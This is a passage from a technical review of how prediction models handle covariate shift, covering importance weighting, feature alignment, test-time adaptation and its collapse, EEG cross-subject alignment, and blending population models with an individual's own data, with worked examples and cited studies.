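Their experiments give more direct evidence. They used ten public datasets, adding pure noise inputs where necessary to give each at least 32 inputs. They split each dataset into a source and a target with an effective share below 1%, then fitted decision trees. From 7,200 simulated splits, they kept the 75 for each dataset in which a tree trained on target data had the greatest advantage, so there was a lot of room for weighting to help. The table shows the target error relative to an unweighted tree, averaged over the datasets.

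| Weights and inputs | Numerical outcomes | Datasets improved | Two-class outcomes | Datasets improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights, all inputs | 1.34 | 1 of 10 | 1.28 | 0 of 10 |
| Estimated weights, all inputs | 1.17 | 2 of 10 | 1.17 | 0 of 10 |
| Estimated weights, selected inputs | 0.92 | 9 of 10 | 0.95 | 6 of 10 |

Weighting by the exact ratio made the results worse. Estimated weights did less harm, probably because the penalty used in estimating them kept them less extreme. Maia Polo and Vicente conclude that small effective samples cause most of the harm, and they recommend selecting inputs before weighting. Their conclusion seems right, but the case for their recommendation is weaker because they did not test an unweighted tree with the selected inputs. Some of the improvement in the last row may come from dropping useless inputs, although decision trees are fairly good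 at ignoring them.

*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives theoretical support for the same strategy. It shows that, with enough data and under certain conditions, weighting on a summary that loses no relevant information gives a lower expected target error than weighting on the original inputs. Such a summary is hard to find because an input that barely varies in the source will look irrelevant there, even if it matters a great deal for the target.

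### When the target is one person

A single person's x* is a point, so no ordinary density ratio exists. Chen and colleagues classify this kind of case as singular support and note that no method can estimate the ratio consistently. The remaining options are to add assumptions or to smooth the target, which changes the quantity being estimated.

Smoothing here means using a narrow imaginary target, such as N(x*, h²), as Kanamori and Shimodaira suggest. With h = 0.5, the best line is off by only 0.1h² = 0.025 at x*, wherever x* is. With unlimited data, this would reduce the bias at x = 4 from 1.5 to 0.025. But with 10,000 source cases, the effective sample size is about 6,600 for a person at x* = 0 and less than one for a person at x* = 4.

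As h shrinks, the source density hardly changes across the window, so dividing by it makes almost no difference. The weights then depend only on how close each source case is to x*, so importance weighting becomes local regression. Its precision depends on the local sample size n · p_source(x*), as it did for nearest neighbours. Reweighting therefore has no advantage over a local method for an atypical individual, and both fail because the source data contain too few people near x*.

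Bargagli-Stoffi, Landry and colleagues (2025), in *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning*, take a view close to Storkey's, that weighting has no direct benefit for predicting one person whose inputs are known. Local weights can still help if a linear model is misspecified and the person has many neighbours.

### Limiting the largest weights

Most repairs reduce variance but add some bias. The table shows the results of two of them on the running example with a target of N(3,1). The bias is the error that would remain with unlimited data.

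| Weights | Average squared bias | Effective cases out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.19 | 10,000 |
| Flattened, w^0.5 | 0.16 | 1,054 |
| Clipped at 10 | 0.11 | 630 |
| Full | 0.02 | 1 |

**Clipping** replaces w with min(w, B) for some limit B. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, measure what it gives up:

Δ_B = E_source[max(w(X) − B, 0)]

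Weights clipped at 10 fail to represent 1% of the target when the target is N(1,1), but 65% when it is N(3,1). In the second case, the reweighted source has a mean of about 2, so the analyst has in effect fitted a model for a population closer to the source than the target is.

Wang and Goel also show how to estimate Δ_B, the missing share, without outcome data. True weights average 1 over the source, so the missing share is the amount by which the average clipped weight falls below 1. Wang and Goel clip while estimating the ratio rather than afterwards, which makes the estimate more stable. The amount of data they need depends on B instead of the largest true ratio. Their guarantees are for prediction intervals, where the analyst can compensate for the missing share by aiming for higher coverage, but point predictions have no such simple correction.

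**Flattening** raises the ratio to a power λ between 0 and 1. For the two bell curves, the weights w^λ are exactly those for a target centred at λδ. With λ = 0.5, the analyst fits a line for N(1.5,1), halfway to the real target. This removes most of the bias because the bias grows steeply with distance.

The best λ depends on the size of the shift, the noise and how wrong the model is. Analysts often choose it by weighted cross-validation, which relies on the same unstable weights. In *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) instead fit the model at several values of λ and average the predictions, using a criterion computed from the data to set the proportions. If the model is misspecified, the result approaches the best possible average of the candidates as the sample grows. A version with a stronger penalty relies almost entirely on the unweighted fit when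 the model is correct.

**Relative ratios** compare the target with a mixture of the two populations instead of with the source:

φ(x) = p_target(x) / (α · p_target(x) + (1 − α) · p_source(x))

This can't exceed 1/α, which makes it much easier to estimate. Using φ directly as a weight introduces a bias like that of clipping, because φ understates the largest ratios.

*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses φ only as an intermediate step. The method estimates φ, cuts off the highest values, and converts the result back to w using w = (1 − α)φ / (1 − αφ). The paper proves that regression with these weights can learn at a nearly optimal rate even when the true ratio has no upper limit. The proof requires, among other conditions, that φ is smooth, that the average of some power of w higher than the second is finite,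 and that the number of unlabelled inputs grows fast enough relative to the number of outcomes.

An unbounded ratio is not necessarily severe. In an example from the same paper, source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the target density is −log(x), so the ratio rises without limit near zero. Yet the average of w² is only 2, so half the sample remains effective. For bell curves three standard deviations apart, the average of w³ is also finite, but it is about 500 billion. A theorem that requires only a finite average applies to both cases, even though the difference between them matters in practice to an analyst with 10,000 records. Converting φ back to w is also a problem, because a small change in φ can produce a large change in w. With α = 0.5, a φ of 1.98 corresponds to a weight of 99 and a φ of 1.99 to a weight of 199.

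**Doubly robust correction** adds a second model, f̂, which predicts the outcome from the inputs. Kato and colleagues estimate the target loss of a simpler model g as

average over source of ŵ · [(Y − g)² − (f̂ − g)²] + average over target of (f̂ − g)²

The target average uses f̂'s predictions in place of outcomes, and the weighted source average corrects for f̂'s errors. The fitted g converges to the best g for the target if either ŵ or f̂ converges to the truth. To keep overfitting from masking errors in ŵ and f̂, Kato and colleagues estimate both on one half of the data, evaluate the loss on the other half, and then swap the halves.

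Reweighting does little for an atypical individual because the correction relies on the predictor f̂'s errors on source cases near the target, and there are hardly any of those. The prediction then depends on how f̂ extrapolates. Someone who trusts that extrapolation can use f̂ without the weights.

### When weighting is unnecessary or harmful

If the model family contains the true relation, weighted and unweighted fits approach the same answer, as Shimodaira showed, and the weights usually only add variance. This is a good reason to try a better model before weighting.

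Flexible methods often come close enough to the true relation for the same logic to apply. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, review results showing that nearest neighbours and kernel ridge regression, a method for fitting smooth curves, can learn the relation without weights when it is as smooth as the method assumes. They then prove that when this assumption is wrong, for instance because the relation has a sudden jump and the method fits only smooth curves, the unweighted fit approaches the best curve for the source, while the weighted fit approaches the best curve for the target. A flexible model is still usually less badly misspecified than a straight line.

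Deep networks can make weights irrelevant in a different way. If a network fits every training outcome perfectly, every loss is zero, and weighting the losses changes nothing. A classifier's losses never quite reach zero, but in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) found a similar pattern. Weights affected networks early in training, and the effect faded once the networks had separated the training classes. Penalising large network parameters or using batch normalisation restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not.

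Their weights differed mainly by class, not by input, so the experiments are indirect evidence about covariate shift. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small student-style project, reported the same fading and found little difference in accuracy when it tested covariate shift. Large networks may still need correction. In the simplified networks that Tripuraneni and colleagues analysed, the gap between source and target error shrank as the models grew, but a network unaffected by its importance weights will still extrapolate in a way that depends on its architecture and training.

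Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues tested weighting on real data. They trained a model on Flemish students' financial literacy scores to predict scores for students in Wallonia, the French-speaking part of Belgium, where nobody had given the test. Weighting barely changed the quality of the predictions, which they take as a sign that the covariate shift was limited. However, they had no Walloon scores to check against, so they could not directly measure whether weighting helped there.

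Weighting did help in a study of surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used records from six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan. Predicted risks of recurrence were less accurate at hospitals whose patients differed more from the training patients (rank correlations of 0.61 and 0.74 in two treatment groups). The researchers sorted training patients into bands by predicted risk, then weighted the bands to match the spread of risk implied by a meta-analysis. The weighting made predicted risks more accurate in most comparisons, most clearly for all the outside hospitals combined (p = 0.037), and barely changed how well the models ranked patients.

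Using a handful of bands produces far fewer extreme weights than estimating a ratio over every input, which may be why the method worked. Because the bands are based on the risk of the outcome, the weights also partly adjust for how common recurrence is, so the method isn't a pure correction for covariate shift. It was also meant to produce a model that does well on average across hospitals. If a patient is unlike anyone in the training hospital, there are still no similar cases to weight more heavily.

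## Feature alignment and test-time adaptation, and where they fail

Reweighting changes how much each source case counts, so it cannot help where there are no source cases. Feature alignment instead transforms each input x into a representation z = g(x), where g is a network trained to make the source and target distributions of z similar. A classifier trained on source labels then predicts from z for both populations. For example, if two scanners' images differ only in brightness, a representation that ignores brightness makes them comparable.

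The best-known method is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which Ganin and colleagues proposed in 2016. It trains these parts together, using labelled source cases and unlabelled target cases:

- The feature network g computes z.
- The classifier h predicts the outcome from z and learns from the source labels.
- The discriminator guesses from z whether a case came from the source or the target.

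Each update to g makes the classifier's task easier and the discriminator's task harder. Other methods skip the discriminator and minimise a distance, such as the maximum mean discrepancy, between the two distributions of z.

### The bound behind alignment

The theoretical case for alignment comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They consider two-class problems where R is simply the error rate. Leaving out a term for sampling error, they prove that every classifier h in a model family satisfies

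R_target(h) ≤ R_source(h) + ½d + λ

- **R_source(h)** is the classifier's error rate in the source, which the analyst can estimate from source labels.
- **d** is the divergence between the populations. Take any two classifiers in the family and find how often they disagree in the source and in the target. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two rates, over all pairs. Estimating it takes only inputs.
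- **λ** is the error of the best joint predictor, meaning the lowest total of source error and target error that any single classifier in the family can reach. Measuring it takes target labels.

The proof compares h with the best joint predictor, h*. In the target, h's error rate is at most h*'s error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½d higher in the target than in the source. In the source, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

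With a source error of 10%, a largest gap of 15 percentage points and a λ of 5%, the target error is at most 30%. The sampling term makes the bound much weaker in practice. For a family with a VC dimension (a measure of flexibility) of 10 and 10,000 unlabelled cases from each population, it adds another 57 points at 95% confidence. The bound is therefore more useful for designing methods than for predicting anyone's error.

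DANN tries to reduce the first two terms. But λ also depends on the representation, and alignment can increase it without any visible sign.

### Perfect alignment, wrong classes

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard counterexample. Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, and target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2. Inputs between −0.5 and 1.5 belong to class 1 and all others to class 0, so one simple rule classifies both populations perfectly.

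Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input makes both populations uniform between 0 and 1. The two distributions then match exactly, but the alignment gives people the same values as others from the opposite class. The last column of the table shows a different alignment, which also reverses the order of the target inputs.

| Person | x | True class | z, shifted | z, shifted and reversed |
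|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | −0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Source B | −0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Target C | 1.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Target D | 1.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

After the shift, a classifier that is perfect in the source misclassifies everyone in the target. Any classifier's source and target error rates now add up to exactly 1, so λ has risen from 0 to 1. Without alignment, a threshold at −0.5 learned from the source would put the whole target in class 1 and be wrong only half the time.

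The reversed alignment produces no errors in either population. Both alignments match the distributions perfectly, so unlabelled data can't show which one is right. The simple shift also turns a covariate shift into a conditional shift, because the same z goes with different classes in the two populations.

The source and target don't overlap here, so the covariate shift assumption alone guarantees almost nothing. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) points out that a learned representation can also introduce an error the analyst cannot observe. An appendix to *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes a problem in which a classifier trained only on the source works in the target, but aligning the features makes its predictions there worse than random guessing.

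Alignment also causes errors when the outcome is more common in one population than in the other. If the features z have the same distribution in both, the classifier must predict disease equally often in both. Suppose 10% of source patients and 50% of target patients are ill. The classifier's error rates in the two populations must then add up to at least 40 percentage points, whatever share of patients it labels as ill. Zhao and colleagues prove a related bound that also covers imperfect alignment, but it is looser and gives a minimum of only about 7 points here.

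They saw a pattern consistent with this when they ran DANN on datasets of handwritten digits and house numbers, in which some digits are more common than others. Accuracy on the target rose quickly for about the first ten iterations, then slowly declined while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. An analyst without target labels could not see this decline, and so would not know when to stop training.

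### Alignment on medical data

*How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (2026) compared eight adaptation methods on medical images. When the researchers used target labels to choose each method's settings, a model without adaptation scored 60.7 on the target, DANN scored 63.8, and the best method, a related one called CDAN, scored 65.4. A model trained on the target scored 74.4, so CDAN closed only about a third of the gap between that model and the unadapted one.

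An analyst who needs adaptation usually has no target labels for choosing settings. Choosing them by source error instead gave scores of 57.9 for the unadapted model, 62.0 for DANN and 62.5 for CDAN. Four of the eight adaptation methods did worse than no adaptation, and one scored 45.0. Importance-weighted cross-validation, which is designed for choosing settings without target labels, left five of the eight below the unadapted model. DANN and CDAN did not fall below it under either selection method, but an analyst could not have known beforehand to pick those two.

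Results on patient records are weaker still. *Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that DANN brought minimal improvements on two large collections of hospital records, although an oracle model showed that much larger ones were possible. The paper attributes this to the coarse division of patients in DANN's training data, and a method with finer divisions did better. These tests moved models between groups of patients, so they are only indirect evidence about moving a model to another hospital.

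Removing what differs between populations can also remove useful information. Doctors order tests according to how ill a patient seems, so the timing of tests helps to predict death, but ordering habits vary. Developers often discard this information, hoping the model will transfer better. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) instead used it in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, training a network to predict when the next test will happen and which of 21 tests a patient has had, alongside the risk of death. When trained on intensive-care patients admitted on weekdays and applied to weekend admissions, the network transferred better than models that ignored test-ordering patterns.

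### Adapting a model during use

Alignment requires both the source data and the target inputs during training, while test-time adaptation requires only the trained model and the unlabelled inputs it receives in use. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) surveys more than 400 papers and finds that the large majority of methods address covariate shift.

Two of the simplest algorithms work on a network's normalisation layers. Such a layer takes each internal feature u and computes

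γ · (u − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are the scale and shift the network learned in training. Normally μ and σ come from the source. The second algorithm is Tent (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020).

| | Normalisation update | Tent |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | A trained network and a batch of unlabelled target inputs | The same |
| What changes | μ and σ, recomputed from the batch | μ and σ, then γ and β |
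| What guides the change | The batch's own averages | The entropy of the predictions |
| What comes out | Predictions for the batch | Predictions for the batch, and an altered network for the next one |

Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is. For class probabilities p_c it equals −Σ p_c log p_c, which is zero when one class has all the probability. Tent repeats four steps:

1. Recompute μ and σ for every feature from the new batch.
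2. Predict the batch and output the predictions.
3. Average the entropy of those predictions.
4. Nudge γ and β in the direction that lowers this average, leaving over 99% of the network's parameters alone.

The rationale is that confident predictions tend to be right more often, so making predictions more confident might also make them more accurate. The table gives error rates from the same paper. The last column gives the results for a method that trained on source and target data together.

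| Source and target | No adaptation | Normalisation update | Tent | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear to corrupted photographs, 10 classes | 40.8% | 17.3% | 14.3% | 16.7% |
| Clear to corrupted photographs, 100 classes | 67.2% | 42.6% | 37.3% | 47.0% |
| House numbers to handwritten digits | 18.2% | 15.7% | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| Handwritten digits to house numbers | 71.3% | Not reported | 79.8% | 38.7% |

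For corrupted photographs, recomputing averages removed more than half of the errors in the 10-class test, and Tent removed some of the rest. These are large gains for little computation. Noise and blur change a network's features but not what the photograph shows, so undoing the change in features is the right correction.

The same update can make predictions worse when the difference is real. In the running example, suppose the target follows N(3,1) and the analyst standardises each input before applying the source's line. The update subtracts 3, so the input for a person at x = 4 becomes 1 and the prediction drops from 4.1 to 1.1. The true average is 5.6, so the squared bias rises from 2.25 to about 20. If a faulty instrument had added 3 to every reading, subtracting 3 would have been correct. If the analyst computed the person's deviation score after the update, it would also fall, and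 someone highly atypical would look ordinary.

### From confident errors to collapse

The bottom row of the table shows a large shift, under which the unadapted network was wrong in 71% of cases. Tent cannot detect these errors, so it reinforces wrong predictions along with right ones.

Suppose a classifier gives seven patients a 73% probability of being healthy and three a 73% probability of being ill, and adaptation can only add the same shift to everyone's log-odds. A shift towards "healthy" makes seven predictions more confident and three less confident, so average entropy falls. Further steps in that direction keep lowering it, and eventually the three predictions also switch to "healthy". After that, each step makes all ten predictions more confident. By the time the shift reaches 3, average entropy has fallen from 0.58 to 0.17 and the classifier calls everyone healthy, even if its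 three original diagnoses of illness were correct.

*CAMA* (2026) proves the last stage for any number of classes. The largest probability in a prediction with entropy H is at least exp(−H), so if every case in a batch has the same top class, the average probability of that class is at least exp(−L), where L is the average entropy. This bound is 84% when L is 0.17 and 99% when L is 0.01. The paper also shows that a step that changes a prediction's raw outputs to lower its entropy keeps the same class on top, so the process doesn't reverse itself.

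In real networks, Tent can also lower entropy by changing the scales γ. This might separate healthy people from ill people more clearly, or it might only enlarge the raw outputs, which raises the model's confidence without changing its predictions. *ZeroSiam* (2025) describes both this inflation and the drift to one dominant class as shortcuts. It reports that collapse is more likely with weaker starting models, because entropy is a less reliable guide when predictions are inaccurate. A large shift makes any model weaker in this sense.

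One response is to adapt to only some of the cases. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, found that adapting to high-entropy predictions could make a network less accurate. Their method, EATA, skips those cases and also cases whose predictions resemble the recent average. It penalises changes to parameters that mattered for the source domain, because adapted networks otherwise got worse at classifying ordinary images. But an entropy filter keeps confident errors and can't separate right from wrong predictions that are equally confident. In the ten-patient example, all the predictions start with the same entropy, so a strict threshold would skip all ten and leave the classifier unchanged, while a looser one would keep all ten and the drift would begin.

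Researchers disagree about how common collapse is. Han, Na and Hwang (2025), in *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, observe that entropy minimisation often ends with the model predicting one class for all images. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) calls models highly prone to collapse over long periods and uses benchmarks designed to provoke it. By contrast, *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) ran normalisation updates, Tent and a version of EATA through 256 consecutive batches without a reset and found no collapse. That test used corrupted photographs in 10 classes, where the unadapted network already does fairly well, so its result is compatible with the other two papers' findings.

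A method's average accuracy can hide a collapse on some kinds of data. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) compared methods on 15 kinds of corrupted images under several protocols. Under one protocol, Tent averaged 24.1% accuracy, but it scored 69.8% on brightened images and 1.5% on foggy ones. EATA averaged 38.2%, and ReCAP, the best of the existing methods, averaged 46.9%. The paper's remedy is to store a small set of cases, reclassify them regularly, and reset the model if too many fall into a single class.

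### Adapting to one person

Most of the successes above came with large, shuffled batches of many different images. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) lists three harder settings that researchers now test: a changing mix of classes, batches of one, and several kinds of shift at once. A single person's data can easily have all three.

When batch normalization uses statistics from a test batch of one input, the mean μ of each feature equals that input's own value u. In a network for tabular data, u − μ is then zero for every feature, so everyone gets the same prediction. The problem is smaller in image networks, which also average over positions within the image. Minimizing entropy doesn't help either, because the easiest way to lower the entropy of a single prediction is to raise the probability of the class that is already most likely.

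Test-time adaptation can fail when the inputs in a batch are correlated. Suppose a feature averages 1 in normal heartbeats and −1 in abnormal ones, and the training batches contained equal numbers of both. A healthy person's batch contains only normal heartbeats, so its mean is 1. The update subtracts that mean, which moves a typical normal heartbeat to 0, halfway between the classes.

**No labels for choosing settings.** Adaptation can help or destroy the model, depending on the learning rate and the number of steps. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025), which covers medical image segmentation, found performance highly sensitive to such settings. It also describes entropy and similar substitutes for labels as unstable across hospitals. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and Trzciński, 2024) compared ways of choosing settings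 and found that only those that used some supervision, such as a few labelled target cases, worked consistently. The only adaptation method that was robust to the choice resets the model after every step, which also prevents errors from accumulating.

For populations, test-time adaptation can make accuracy easier to estimate without labels. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, measured how often pairs of networks agree, which requires no labels. Across many networks, agreement in the target plotted against agreement in the source often follows a straight line, and accuracy follows nearly the same line. An analyst can therefore fit the line to agreement and use it to convert source accuracy into an estimate of target accuracy. For one kind of noisy photograph, this estimate was off by 12.0 percentage points before adaptation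 and by 2.3 after Tent. On the same family of corruptions, using the estimate to choose settings gave accuracy within 1% of the best available. However, the method needs a collection of networks and enough target inputs to measure agreement precisely, and one patient can rarely supply that many inputs.

### Monitoring a model that keeps changing

If adaptation can fail silently, users need an alarm that works without labels. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, built one from the model's uncertainty (1 minus its largest class probability). For error rates, their lower bound is essentially

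target error ≥ (share of target predictions that are uncertain) − (share of source predictions that are uncertain but correct)

If 40% of target predictions are uncertain, and 6% of source predictions were uncertain but correct, the target error is at least 34%. Tent makes all predictions look more certain over time, so the method uses 1,000 labelled source cases to redefine "uncertain" after every update. It raises an alarm when the lower bound, averaged over the stream so far and adjusted for sampling error, exceeds the source error by more than a chosen tolerance. The confidence sequences described earlier keep the false alarm rate within a set limit under continuous checking. These experiments used a fairly high limit of 20%.

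With severe noise on photographs, the alarm sounded in fewer than 25 steps for every adaptation method in the main test. It stayed silent on ordinary photographs and on satellite images where the model's error rose but stayed within the tolerance. In another test, a very high learning rate, set deliberately to make Tent collapse, soon led the model to assign every image to one class. The monitor detected the failure shortly afterwards.

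The bound assumes that uncertain but correct predictions are no more common in the target than in the source, or that confident errors offset any increase. This assumption held in nearly all the experiments on adapted models, but checking it requires target labels. Schirmer and colleagues also warn that the delay may be too long where late detection has serious consequences. The delay matters more for one person, because a short record may end before the alarm has enough data. The alarm is also based on an average over the whole stream, so it can't identify which predictions are wrong.

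### Reading brain signals across people

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. One use is to detect which hand a person imagines moving, so that they can control a device. Each person contributes few recordings, so developers pool recordings from many people. The signals depend on anatomy, electrode placement and state of mind.

Lopes, Schwartz and colleagues (2026), in *Learning aligned EEG representations with subject-specific encoders*, studied 44 people in four datasets, each with two movements to tell apart. In their plots, one person's signals from two sessions overlapped heavily, while the signals of two people doing the same task were clearly separate. The plots are only illustrations from a few people, but they suggest that signals shift much more between people than between one person's sessions.

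Euclidean Alignment, a simple correction that needs no labels, reduces this difference. It uses each trial's covariance matrix, which describes how strongly the signal at each electrode varies and how the signals vary together. The method averages these matrices over a person's first 24 trials to get a matrix R, then multiplies every trial by R^(−1/2), the inverse square root of R. If the electrodes were uncorrelated and one had a variance of 4, its signal would be halved. After the correction, everyone's signals have roughly the same average covariance.

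Euclidean Alignment raised a person's accuracy by a median of 6.6 to 7.8 percentage points across three types of network. It helped 77% of people with two of the networks and 89% with the third. This is one of the clearer successes for individuals, and it needs only a couple of dozen unlabelled trials. But the experimental setting was favourable. In one dataset, the 24 trials match a run with 12 trials of each movement, so the correction could not treat an unusual mix of movements as a trait of the person. People using a device at home would not produce such a balanced sample.

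Lopes and colleagues then gave each person in the training set a separate encoder, the part of the network that turns signals into features, but used one classifier for everyone. For a new person, they tried all the existing encoders on 48 labelled trials, copied the best one and trained it further on the same trials. The table shows the change in median accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a shared encoder. Both methods used Euclidean Alignment.

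| Dataset | EEGNet | AttentionBaseNet | CTNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNCI2015-001, 12 people | +5.3 | +7.4 | +4.6 |
| Weibo2014, 10 people | +8.6 | +3.3 | −7.2 |
| BNCI2014-001, 9 people | −7.1 | +5.4 | −4.2 |

In the fourth dataset, the changes ranged from −2.5 to +1.4. When the results for all 44 people were pooled, only AttentionBaseNet improved significantly, by a median of 1.9 points. Lopes and colleagues conclude that separate encoders and Euclidean Alignment have much the same effect, so someone who already uses one gains little from adding the other. They do not claim a gain in accuracy over a shared network with further training.

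Choosing the wrong encoder explains some of the losses. Picking each person's encoder by its test score raised the gains on BNCI2015-001 to between 9.2 and 14.6 points. That is an optimistic upper limit, since the best of eleven noisy scores will look good partly by luck. Using one shared encoder with a small correction for each person, with as few as 26 to 44 parameters, improved average accuracy by 2.0 to 4.0 points over separate full encoders.

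Researchers are also trying to adapt EEG models without labelled trials. *HSTTA* (2026) addresses the harder task of identifying which image a person is looking at. For a new person, most existing methods rank the right image first less than 20% of the time. When the model is unsure of the exact image, HSTTA trains it on a broader category instead. It sets the threshold for "unsure" by checking whether repeated responses to the same image lead to the same prediction. This catches inconsistent predictions but not an error that the model makes every time.

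For some people in the study by Lopes and colleagues, accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing, whichever method the researchers tried. One person averaged 52.6% across 18 combinations of network, alignment and encoder choice. These people's signals may be too noisy, or their brain activity may relate to the task in an unusual way, and recentring the signals would fix neither problem. Another person averaged 72.7%, but their accuracy had a standard deviation of 18.3 points across combinations. The right method would make a great difference to this person's accuracy, but finding it takes labelled trials of their own.

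## Blending a population model with the individual's own data

A phone keyboard should suggest different words to different people after "I live in the state of". Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Three Approaches for Personalization with Applications to Federated Learning* to show why one model trained on everybody serves most users badly. Although the phrase is the same for every user, a model can use the sentences each person has already finished to tell users apart.

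An analyst who knows some of a person's outcomes can make one prediction from the source and another from the person's own data. The first may be wrong for this person, and the second may rest on too little data to trust. Blending takes a weighted average of the two.

### The best weight

Suppose a person returns to a clinic ten times with the same input x, and the noise in each outcome has variance 1. The average of the ten outcomes is an unbiased estimate of the person's true average, with variance v = 0.1. The source prediction misses that true average by a bias b. If the source gets weight w, the blend's expected squared distance from the truth is

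w²b² + (1 − w)²v

This is smallest when wb² = (1 − w)v, which gives

w = v / (v + b²)

In the running example, the source's straight line has a squared bias of 0.01 at x = 0, so the source should get a weight of 0.91. At x = 3.3 the squared bias is about 1, so the weight should be 0.09. The formula also works for a conditionally atypical person, because b is how far the source prediction is from the person's true average outcome, whatever the reason. For someone at x = 0 with an average outcome of 2, the squared bias is 3.6 and the source should get a weight of 0.03.

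Chen, Owen and Shi (2013), in *Data enriched linear regression*, derive the same weight, but add the source estimate's own variance to b². They also measure the benefit in extra observations. However large the source is, it is worth at most σ²/b² additional outcomes from the person, where σ² is the noise variance. This limit is 100 outcomes for the person at x = 0, one for the person at x = 3.3, and about a quarter of one for the conditionally atypical person. It doesn't grow with the person's own data, so even 100 extra outcomes hardly matter to someone who already has 10,000.

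### One weight for everybody

Developers often choose a single weight and use it for every user. If the person at x = 3.3 gets the weight of 0.91 that suits the person at x = 0, their error is 0.91² × 1 + 0.09² × 0.1, or about 0.83, compared with 0.10 from their own data alone. This is negative transfer, meaning that using the source makes the prediction worse. With v = 0.1, a weight of 0.91 increases the error for everyone whose squared bias is above 0.12.

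Reporting only the average error across users can hide the harm that blending does to atypical users. Suppose 95% of users have a squared bias of 0.01 and 5% have a squared bias of 1. The best single weight is then 0.63, and it cuts the average error from 0.10 to 0.037. Typical users' errors fall to 0.018, but atypical users' errors rise to 0.41, four times the error from using their own data alone.

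### Estimating the weight

In practice nobody knows b. The analyst can see only the gap D between the person's own average and the source prediction, and D² overstates b² by v on average, because the own average is noisy. The simplest rule puts D² in place of b² anyway:

w = v / (v + D²)

Another option is to test whether the gap could be due to chance, then use the person's own data if the test finds a difference and the source if it doesn't. The table compares these rules by their expected squared error around the person's true average, for people with ten outcomes each, assuming normal noise of known variance.

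| Rule | x = 0 (b² = 0.01) | x = 2.7 (b² = 0.4) | x = 3.3 (b² = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 0.01 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Own data only | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Weight of 0.91 for everyone | 0.009 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Best weight, bias known | 0.009 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Weight estimated from the gap | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Test at the 5% level, then choose | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

Estimating the weight halves the typical person's error but raises the error for atypical people by about a fifth, which seems a good trade. Testing first is much riskier for people between these two groups. The test rejects the source only if the gap exceeds 0.62, and the bias at x = 2.7 is 0.63, so the test fails to detect this bias about half the time.

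Making the test stricter or looser doesn't solve the problem. *Divide-and-shrink* (Wang and Lin, 2026) proves for a simple case that, whatever the threshold, testing first does worse than using the target's data alone at some difference between the populations.

Chen, Owen and Shi compared several rules in simulations with 100 observations in the small sample and 1,000 in the large one. Testing first had the highest maximum error. Five-fold cross-validation, which tests weights on held-out fifths of the small sample, had the second highest because it gave the large sample too much weight. The simple rule in the formula above had the lowest. No rule beat the small sample alone at every level of bias, and none could have, because the small sample's mean is **admissible** when the target is a single average. This means that no other estimator is at least as good in every case and better in some.

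### Data-enriched regression

The picture changes when the analyst has to estimate several coefficients at once. Chen, Owen and Shi had a problem at Google in mind, where a small, carefully sampled panel of consumers shared their viewing data and a much larger panel had simply opted in. Their method fits coefficients β to the small sample and β + γ to the large one, and penalises the difference γ:

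minimise Σ_small (Y − Xβ)² + Σ_large (Y − X(β + γ))² + λ · P(γ)

P measures the size of γ. With λ = 0 the two fits are separate, and as λ grows they merge into one pooled fit. For a single person, the small sample would be that person's own record.

They also study a simpler version that averages the two sets of fitted coefficients, with a weight estimated from the gap between them. They prove that this blend has a lower expected error than using only the small sample, however large the bias is, if the model has at least five coefficients, the sample has at least ten more observations than coefficients, and the noise is normal. Using only the small sample is then inadmissible. A person would need at least 15 outcomes for the result to apply to a five-coefficient model.

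One coefficient's gap might be large by chance, but five gaps judged together give a steadier estimate of how far off the source is. The same weight applies to all five.

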